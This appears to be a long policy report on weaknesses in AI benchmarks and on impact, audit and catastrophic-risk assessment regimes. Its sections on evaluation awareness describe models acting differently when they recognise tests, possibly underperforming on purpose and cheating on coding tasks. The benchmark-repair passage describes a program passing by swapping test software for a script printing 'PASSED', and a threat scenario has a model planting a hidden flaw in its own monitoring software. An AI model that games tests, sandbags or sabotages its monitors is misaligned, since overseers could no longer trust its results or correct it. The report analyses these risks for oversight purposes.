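A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer show differences in ability. On an older materials-science test, two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9%. On a harder test described in *FrontierMat* (2026), the same two models were 18.7 points apart. An official who saw only the older scores would have thought the two models equally capable.

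The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro was close to saturation as soon as it appeared, so its makers also published results for a set of 51 hard tasks:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the full set but 29 points lower on the hard tasks. With only 51 hard tasks, Gemini's score on them has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

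Very low scores can mislead too. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the exam's creators tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o 2.7%. This selection made low scores almost certain, so they were poor evidence of how much the models knew overall.

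### One success or consistent success

Most benchmarks count how often a model is right on one try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 18 models did on a test of consistency designed by Google researchers. The test has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong.

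The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Small failure rates add up over repeated use, so a model that is right 97% of the time will get through 20 independent tries without a mistake only 54% of the time.

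The relevant score depends on the harm. A criminal who wants a working piece of malicious code can ask ten times and keep the version that runs, so what matters is whether the model succeeds at least once in several tries. Consistency matters more when the user cannot check the answer. A novice following 20 laboratory steps may not notice an error in the seventh, and an AI agent controlling equipment can do damage with a single mistake. A high score on one try can therefore understate the risk of misuse and overstate how safely an agent will work.

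### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark, like a red-team test, is less informative if the model recognises it and acts differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model about them, for example whether an interaction seemed to serve a practical purpose or to assess the model.

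The reported metric was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest tested model scored higher than its older ones. Models released since then can probably do better.

Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. A model that acts on recognising a test might behave well because it expects scrutiny, or badly because it believes nothing in the test is real. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities.

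Developers and outside evaluators have discarded test results because models often remarked that they were being tested. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results from scenarios that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The model had often said it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator later declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it made such remarks so often.

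The trend continued in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. They voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

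Anthropic also checked the model's internal activity for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A judge rated whether that recognition had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The article criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the recognition made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

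A regulator could at least calculate a pessimistic limit on the rate of misconduct. Suppose auditors saw misconduct in 2% of all records, and all of it occurred in the 57% where recognition did not affect choices. The rate in those records would be 3.5%, less than double the overall rate. If recognition had affected choices in 95% of records, the same overall rate would mean a rate of 40% in the other 5%. This calculation assumes that the records unaffected by recognition resemble real use, which nobody has established.

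Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a programming task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice called the results very tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used one task.

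Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that recognition of tests had risen significantly but had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues that similarly found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. Models are known to be able to recognise tests, but how much this changes their behaviour seems to vary from model to model, so developers need to measure the effect for each new one.

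### From an ability to actual harm

The last premise is that the ability would make a difference to someone trying to cause harm. Heron's 500 questions do not test whether a novice can obtain a virus, handle it without killing it, or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. An expert who already knows the answers gains little from being given them, and a novice may not know which questions to ask. The uplift studies described earlier address this gap directly.

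Cybersecurity benchmarks are closer to real attacks, since a model can find actual flaws in actual software, but their scores can still be a poor guide to practical effect. On Anthropic's benchmark of 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, about eight points more than the 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in the company's own searches for flaws. The two comparisons use different older models, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how a score near its maximum can leave little room to register an improvement that matters a great deal in practice.

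The benchmark also consists of flaws that were already public, so a model's training data may describe some of them. An attacker would be most interested in flaws that nobody has reported. The ability to find those is better evidence of danger, but there is no answer key for them, so experts have to confirm each discovery.

### Which scores developers publish

A regulator normally sees the results a developer chooses to release. Developers can make a model look better without falsifying anything by choosing among benchmarks, question sets and test set-ups. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80% and its developer runs five benchmarks of the same ability, each with 500 questions. If the developer publishes only the best result, the published score will average about 82%.

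Developers have also left out some benchmark problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 problems and Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Some problems would not run reliably on a company's computers, which is a legitimate reason to drop them. In the worst case, if a model solved 75% of 477 problems and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be about 72%. The actual effect was probably much smaller, since one model's score changed by only a tenth of a point when Epoch AI removed 16 problems for the same reason.

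The test set-up can matter more than the missing questions. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gave models on the same benchmark, and their scores rose significantly. Developers have a reason to use the best available set-up when they want an impressive product launch, and a reason to use a weaker one when they want to show that a model is below a danger threshold. A risk assessment needs the best set-up because attackers will look for it too.

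Withholding a result can be the honest choice, as when Anthropic withheld one for Haiku 4.5 and explained why. Readers then know that the test did not work, but not how the model behaves.

### What the repairs cost

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against leaks. Google released only about a fifth of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam, and OpenAI has called for more privately written benchmarks. But when questions are hidden, as MLCommons' prompts are, outsiders cannot easily find faults like those engineers discovered in SWE-bench Verified by reading the tasks. Secrecy is also harder to guarantee once testers send the questions to a developer's servers. A regulator could let independent experts inspect private questions under a confidentiality agreement, though this requires scarce staff.

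New questions reduce the effect of past leaks on benchmark scores. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public contest for tasks that frontier models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). But scores on a revised benchmark can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 80.3% before the repairs to 99.4% afterwards, partly because the models improved and partly because the questions did. Testers can separate the two effects by running older models on the new version, if those models are still available. Choosing questions that current models fail also makes scores low by design, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam.

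Repairing existing questions is slow. For the new SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspect tasks. After a reviewer edited a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The project repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. A program that fixed nothing could also get full marks by replacing part of the test software with a script that printed "PASSED", so Dan and colleagues now move each model's work to a clean copy of the system before grading it.

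Error bars are the cheapest repair because the basic formula needs only the score and the number of questions. Measuring how much a model's score varies between runs costs more because testers must pay for every run. Publishing a margin of error discourages companies from advertising meaningless differences. On the repaired benchmark, for example, the ranges for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 largely overlap. But a precise margin around a contaminated score may give readers false confidence, and error bars don't show whether the test measures the right ability.

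Outside replication can expose selective reporting and unusual set-ups, but not a fault that every laboratory copies, such as a wrong reference answer. Limited access also hinders outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, the safeguards sent about 8% of tasks to a weaker model. Independent testers had to decide whether to score the product as customers would use it or try to isolate the model itself. Outsiders often have the least access to the most dangerous version of a model. They could not test Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

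Realistic trials, in which people or agents attempt whole tasks, give the best evidence about harm. They are also the slowest and most expensive tests, and the developer may have released a more capable model by the time a large trial is finished. Testers cannot ethically let volunteers build a weapon, so they have to use a harmless substitute. Small samples also make the results imprecise. If 10 of 20 participants succeed, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, compared with 3.5 points for Heron's 500 questions. A regulator has to choose between precise results on quiz questions and less precise results on tasks closer to the actual danger.

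### The case for imperfect benchmarks

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a flawed test may still show which models are improving and how fast. If a wrong reference answer lowers every model's score equally, it does not affect the difference between them. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Faulty tasks and copied solutions make both figures unreliable, but they are unlikely to account for a rise of 57 points. Results on the repaired version support the view that models had become very good at these tasks.

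Rankings can be stable even when individual scores are uncertain. *FrontierMat* resampled the benchmark's questions 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. Agreement between several benchmarks with different authors and question formats is even stronger evidence. The World Internet Conference relied on public benchmarks of this kind when it concluded that frontier models had continued to improve at software engineering and other complex tasks.

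This is a good defence as long as the errors stay roughly constant, but some grow with time. Public questions spread further into training data each year, newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested, and scores flatten as they approach the maximum. All three can distort a trend. OpenAI judged that, by early 2026, the slow rise in SWE-bench Verified scores reflected models' exposure to the answers more than their skill.

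A trend also cannot show whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold. Rising scores on several independent biology benchmarks would be a good reason to test Heron more closely. But if Larkfield had set its threshold at 80% and Heron scored 78% on 500 questions, Larkfield would not have shown that Heron was below the threshold, because chance alone could explain the difference.

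## How an algorithmic impact assessment works

An algorithmic impact assessment starts from the people a system will affect and the decision they face, and its writers normally complete it before the system goes into use. When a city housing office buys a product built on Heron, those people are the applicants for flats. The office cannot learn from Heron's benchmark scores how the product will treat them.

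Traditional regulation responds to harmful results, while an impact assessment examines the process that produces them. Jia Kai, the Shanghai scholar who commented on China's test standard, gives three reasons why this suits algorithms: the harm depends on the setting in which people use the system, the system's workings are hard to explain, and its errors are probabilistic. If software ranks an applicant fortieth, the applicant cannot tell whether the ranking is wrong, but an office that examines thousands of rankings may find that the software regularly ranks disabled applicants too low.

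### Three models

Jia distinguishes three models that governments can copy: the environmental assessment, the data-protection assessment and the checklist.

Many countries introduced environmental impact assessment in the 1960s and 1970s. Projects with larger expected effects face heavier duties, the public takes part, and planners compare the project with alternatives. For a motorway, these might include another route or not building it.

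The AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, adapted this model for government software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a public agency review a system before acquiring it and disclose its plans. The public would then have a period to comment, followed by a period to challenge the agency on due process grounds. The agency would renew the assessment later. The housing office, for example, would publish its plan before signing a contract, so a tenants' group could object while the office was still free to choose another product. Jia reports criticisms that the environmental model's procedures are burdensome and that full publicity could expose trade secrets.

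The data-protection model comes from Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. An organisation first decides whether its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. If so, it describes the processing, assesses the risks and plans measures to reduce them. If the risk would still be high after these measures, the organisation must consult the data-protection authority before it starts processing the data. It does not have to compare alternatives, and it can choose whether to publish the assessment.

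According to Jia, this privacy is deliberate. A company that can keep its secrets has more reason to cooperate with the regulator and look for good safeguards. But a regulator that works closely with companies out of public view may come to serve their interests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because published data-protection assessments are hard to find.

Jia uses Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, as an example of the checklist approach. Federal departments answer fixed questions about a system, and the answers produce a score. Jia compares China's security assessment of generative services to this model. A checklist gives departments the same starting point, and publishing the results lets outsiders examine them. However, a fixed list may miss a new kind of harm, and officials may learn little about how the system works by choosing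 ready-made answers.

Real schemes mix these models. Canada's is a checklist, but like an environmental assessment it imposes heavier duties on systems with larger effects.

### How Canada scores a system

The Canadian questionnaire had more than 80 questions when Jia wrote in 2024. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 106, of which 65 measure risk and 41 measure safeguards. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system it has built, and then publishes the final results.

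The risk questions fall into six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department adds up its points to get the raw impact score and expresses it as a percentage of 169. The percentage determines the impact level:

| Level | Impact | Score |
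|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions. Every level requires legal consultation, testing, monitoring and a way for people to challenge a decision.

A department can earn up to 77 points on the 41 questions about safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of them, or 62 points, it deducts 15% from its raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

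Suppose a federal department wants to use software to rank applications for housing support, and its raw score is 93 points, or about 55%. That puts the system in level III. If the department also earns 62 points for safeguards, the calculation becomes:

55% × (1 − 0.15) = 46.75%

The system drops to level II. With 61 points for safeguards it would have stayed in level III.

The deduction changes the level only for systems with raw scores a little above a boundary, which in whole percentages means 26% to 29%, 51% to 58%, or 76% to 88%. A system with a raw score of 90% stays in level IV however good its safeguards are.

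### Whether safeguards should lower the level

A department that checks its data, keeps records and offers a working appeal is less likely to harm people than one that does none of this. The deduction rewards these safeguards, and because the department first completes the form during design, it learns about the deduction while it can still change the system. The deduction is also modest, and the department must do well on nearly all the safeguard questions to get it.

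But the level decides which further safeguards are compulsory. In the housing example, dropping from level III to level II removes the requirement that a human make the final decision. Safeguards also mostly make errors rarer or easier to correct, and do little to reduce their severity for a family that wrongly loses a home.

The safeguard score covers many subjects, so points for protecting privacy can help lower the level of a system whose main danger is unfair ranking. Consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn up to 67 and qualify for the deduction.

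Under the Treasury Board's guidance, carrying out the measures required for a level does not change the level; only a new assessment can. But the department must complete a second assessment before launch, and measures it has added by then could count towards its safeguard score. It would be safer to let the raw score decide the compulsory duties and to publish the safeguard score beside it. Readers would then see both how much harm the system could do and how well the department had prepared.

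The scoring can also make a system look less risky than it is, because the guidance tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the score.

The questions about data carry slightly more points than those about effects on people. A system with the maximum score for both "impact" and "decision" would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be in level II, "moderate impact". Real systems are unlikely to have such an extreme profile, since a project that seriously affects people's rights usually scores on several other questions. But a high level requires risks in several areas, and one very grave risk may not be enough.

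### The European rights assessment and its new date

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, rather than the companies that built them, to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A European city's housing office would probably have to carry out an assessment before using Heron to decide who gets housing assistance.

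The office would have to describe:

- how it will use the system, and for what purpose;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms those groups could suffer;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The office then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. It does not have to publish the full assessment, though public bodies enter a summary in the EU database. If the office has already covered some of these points in a data-protection assessment, the rights assessment adds to it. The office may also rely on the provider's existing assessment. This saves work, but a provider in another country may know nothing about local applicants.

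The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the act now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Article 27 is in the postponed part of the act, so there is no evidence yet of how well European organisations will comply with it.

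Organisations that want a method before then can use ISO/IEC 42005, a 2025 international standard. It covers when to assess an AI system, whom to involve and what to record about the system's effects on individuals and society. It sets no pass mark, and auditors cannot certify a company against it because it contains only guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard which auditors do certify against, requires companies to assess the impact of their AI systems but leaves most of the method to them.

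### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. It would have required organisations that used AI for important decisions about people to assess the AI's impact every year, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law omits the annual assessment, the risk-management programme, the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General within 90 days.

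The new duties begin on 1 January 2027 and centre on individual decisions. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an organisation must tell people when it uses such software for decisions about housing, jobs, loans, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. That person can have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Jones Walker notes that the organisation must offer this human review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

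Each applicant sees only their own decision, so someone must examine the decisions together to detect whether a system ranks a whole group too low. This could happen even if every rejected applicant received an accurate notice. Still, an individual applicant may well benefit more from an explanation and a review of their case than from an assessment kept on file.

Enforcement may start later than January. xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, and the court's order also covers the replacement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state adopted its detailed rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to block the law. The Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

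### How an audit differs

An impact assessment describes what a system may do and sets out a planned response, whereas an auditor measures what the system or the organisation has done and compares it with a stated criterion. The housing office's assessment might identify a risk that the software could disadvantage applicants with irregular incomes, and include a commitment that staff will check every low ranking. An auditor would later collect the rankings, measure any disadvantage and find out whether staff had made the checks.

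New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, requires an audit of a narrow kind. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent auditor to examine them every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

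impact ratio = 40% / 50% = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law does not require a tool to reach this or any other ratio. It also does not require the employer to consider age or disability, look for a fairer tool or say what it will do about a poor result. An employer could therefore comply without making an impact assessment. The law is useful here because researchers have studied what organisations do when they must disclose information about an algorithm but decide for themselves whether the duty applies.

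### Evidence of compliance in Canada

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final assessment before a system goes into production. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open portal, "and some are".

One assessment on the portal, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning system that helps manage work on employment insurance claims. The system scored 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. The safeguard score was too low to earn the deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, in level I. At that level, the directive did not require peer review, notice to claimants or analysis of effects on different groups. The 20-page document gives a good deal of detail about the system, such as how officers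 recalculate a claim when someone inquires about it. However, the department itself supplied the answers that exempted it from these requirements.

Outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate from the published assessments alone, because they would also need to know how many systems should have one. The government took a step towards providing that number in November 2025, when it published its first public register of AI in federal departments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Not every AI system in the register makes or supports decisions about people, so a missing assessment does not prove a breach. Scassa proposed that register entries link to any available assessment or at least indicate whether the system has had one. That would let readers distinguish exempt systems from those whose departments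 have not done the required assessment.

### Evidence from New York

In *Null Compliance* (2024), the best-known study of New York's law, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would. Of 391 employers, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

These figures do not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have sent notices by email or hidden the report in an obscure part of their website. The main difficulty is that employers largely decide whether the law covers their software. A tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 34%, and an interview and a test 33% each, is covered. If it weights all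 three equally, it falls outside that part of the definition, although it still uses the same software to help choose candidates. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no report or notice and cannot tell whether the law required one.

Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

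The published results looked good. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study's audits were above 0.8. But employers with poor results had a reason to keep them private, because publishing a bad ratio would give evidence to people who might sue. *Null Compliance* points out that a discrimination case could cost much more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

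Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selected 5 of 10 men and 10 of 40 women in that group, the true selection rates would be 50% for men and about 37% for women, for a ratio of 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that accounting for missing data of this kind could often bring a tool's ratio below 0.8.

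The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, then examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the December 2025 findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. This figure is not a rate of lawbreaking, because one company may account for several of the problems and nobody had yet established a breach, but it does show that the department's reviewers missed many potential problems.

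The department waited for complaints before it acted, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases.

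Both New York studies are weak evidence about assessments that government departments must write, because private employers face different risks from disclosure. They are better evidence about what happens when a law lets organisations decide whether it applies to them and no office checks their decisions.

### Organisations that assess themselves

The people who complete an assessment usually want the project to go ahead. Many answers require judgement, so an official can choose the milder option each time without lying. In Canada, one or two such choices could lower a system by a level if its score is two points above a boundary.

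Canada's central team can correct some of this. It oversees compliance and helps departments interpret the questions, but the guidance only encourages departments to contact it. Departments must have documentary evidence ready in case someone requests it. New York City's records of its own software have a similar weakness. The city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). An agency that doesn't report a tool is unlikely to point out the tool's risks.

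Jia defends self-assessment by arguing that the organisation has information and resources that a regulator lacks. An outsider doing the whole assessment would have to ask the same staff most of the same questions. Jia also accepts that self-assessment without constraints may teach nobody anything, especially when companies and regulators are equally ignorant of a risk. Fixed questions provide one constraint, and checks on a random sample would provide another, because a department that did not know which assessments an inspector would examine would have reason to complete them all carefully. The Comptroller's work in New York shows that the inspector's skill matters as much as whether a check takes place.

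Self-assessment also affects what counts as an impact. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that people construct "impacts" when they decide what an assessment will measure, and that these measures can fail to match the harms people suffer. The housing office might record the average time staff need to process an application because it already has the figures, but those figures would not show that a family missed a flat because the software misread its income.

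### Assessments that come too late

By the time an organisation writes its assessment, it may have signed a contract, trained its staff and announced the new service. Finding the system unsuitable would then be expensive and embarrassing. AI Now therefore proposes that the review come before the purchase.

Canada's two-stage schedule partly addresses this problem, since the department first completes the questionnaire when it can still redesign the system. But the directive only requires the department to publish the final results before production, so it could publish them the day before launch and leave outsiders no time to object. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by officials Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, lists the timing of release among the problems to address.

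An early assessment is limited because nobody can measure a system's error rate before the system exists. Departments must therefore review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The housing office would have reason to review its assessment each time Larkfield updated Heron, even if the office's own product looked the same to staff.

### The missing applicants

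The people with the most to lose often have no part in the assessment. EU data-protection law requires organisations to seek the views of affected people only "where appropriate", and the organisation decides when that is. Under Canada's scoring, a department can earn the deduction without consultation.

Officials can reply that consultation is slow, that companies will not reveal trade secrets at a public meeting, and that few applicants can judge a ranking algorithm. But even applicants who cannot assess the mathematics can explain that people in shared flats lack the documents the software requires.

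San José, California, tried to involve local groups in a pilot that used cameras to spot problems on its streets. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by the research institute Data & Society, describes how companies trained software on the images to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles in which people were living. The institute worked with the city's digital privacy office on an assessment process through which community organisations could respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Those groups could raise harms that an accuracy test does not measure. Software that recognised every tent might do more harm to homeless people than software that often missed them, depending on what the city did with the information.

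### Forms that officials complete and forget

A checklist can lead officials to look for acceptable answers instead of thinking about the system. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* called the early version of Canada's assessment "checklist-style". The Canadian team has kept revising it, and described the process as a work in progress in interviews with the World Privacy Forum for *AI Governance on the Ground*. The June 2025 revision added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, and more space to explain the answers, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

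An open-ended essay gives officials more space than a form, but that helps only the conscientious ones. A form makes every department answer the same questions, including awkward ones it might otherwise leave out, and readers can compare the answers. Canada's form also names the senior official responsible for the programme, so there is someone to question if the answers turn out to be wrong.

The value of the form then depends on what happens after it is completed. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's AI register, notes that the effect of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) includes "harms and redress" among the parts an assessment process needs. The housing office may correctly predict that the software will misread irregular incomes, but applicants benefit only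 if staff correct the rankings or compensate the families who lost a flat. Canada's directive requires a way to challenge decisions at every impact level, but families will seldom use it if they don't know that software ranked them. At the lowest level, a department may not have to tell them, as the employment insurance system shows.

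## Risk assessments of frontier models and who checks them

Completing the Canadian and European forms requires knowing what a system is for. The housing office could describe its system's purpose, the applicants it would rank and the staff who would check the rankings. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, cannot do this for Heron itself, and any list of affected groups would include nearly everyone. Its customers may use the model in any country to write essays, plan deliveries or search a bank's software for flaws, and they will find uses that nobody at Larkfield has thought of.

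Frontier developers therefore start by choosing a few disasters that would be unacceptable anywhere, then work out what a model would have to do to cause one.

### From a disaster back to the model

A catastrophic-risk assessment starts with threat scenarios, which are short accounts of who acts, what the model contributes and how that leads to damage. In one scenario for Heron, a few people without scientific training use it to make a nerve agent. In another, Heron acts without a human attacker and plants a hidden flaw in the software that monitors it while writing code for Larkfield's engineers.

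For each scenario, Larkfield sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes plausible. It might choose the point at which novices with Heron complete a harmless substitute task twice as often as novices with only a search engine. If Heron is clearly below the threshold, Larkfield can argue that the model is unable to do the damage. Otherwise it has to rely on safeguards, such as classifiers, checks on who gets access, monitoring, and protection of the weights against theft. Managers then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and decide whether to accept it.

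For the scenario in which Heron acts against its own developer, the argument is roughly a product:

risk = chance of dangerous goals × chance that monitoring misses an attempt × chance that the model could then cause a catastrophe

With invented figures of 10%, 20% and 1%, the risk is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Suppose Larkfield then learns that its monitoring would miss 60% of attempts, not 20%. The risk triples to 0.06%, which many people would still call low. It stays low because the model has only a 1% chance of being able to do catastrophic damage. If the next version has a 30% chance of being able to do such damage, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1.8%. In practice the factors would probably rise together, since a more capable model is also better at hiding from monitors.

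Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model has dangerous goals, so developers tend to describe it in words such as "low" and "very low". Two people can agree on the word and have very different probabilities in mind.

The method also leaves out harms that don't happen as a single disaster. If products built on Heron rank a few hundred families too low in each of a thousand cities, the combined losses are large, but no catastrophic-risk assessment will include them.

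### What the laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on the same elements, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's rules come from the AI Act and the Code of Practice that developers can sign.

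| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | The same | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no minimum number |
| What officials receive | Regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same, every quarter | A report on each model |
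| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| What the public sees | The developer's safety framework and a summary of its assessment at release | The same | A summary, where the risk makes one necessary |

California lists the same types of incident as New York. The American and European definitions can still lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. Suppose a criminal uses Heron, one instruction at a time, for a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property. On a literal reading, the American clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight may not apply, because a human directed the model throughout. The Code treats a model's contribution to such an attack as a systemic risk regardless of who directs the model. The American laws also require a single incident, so two accidents that each killed 30 people would both fall below the threshold.

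Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before putting the model on the European market. In it, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A regulator can hardly use a verdict of "low risk" without knowing those conditions, because the reasoning may not hold for the next model. The developer also includes any reports from outside evaluators.

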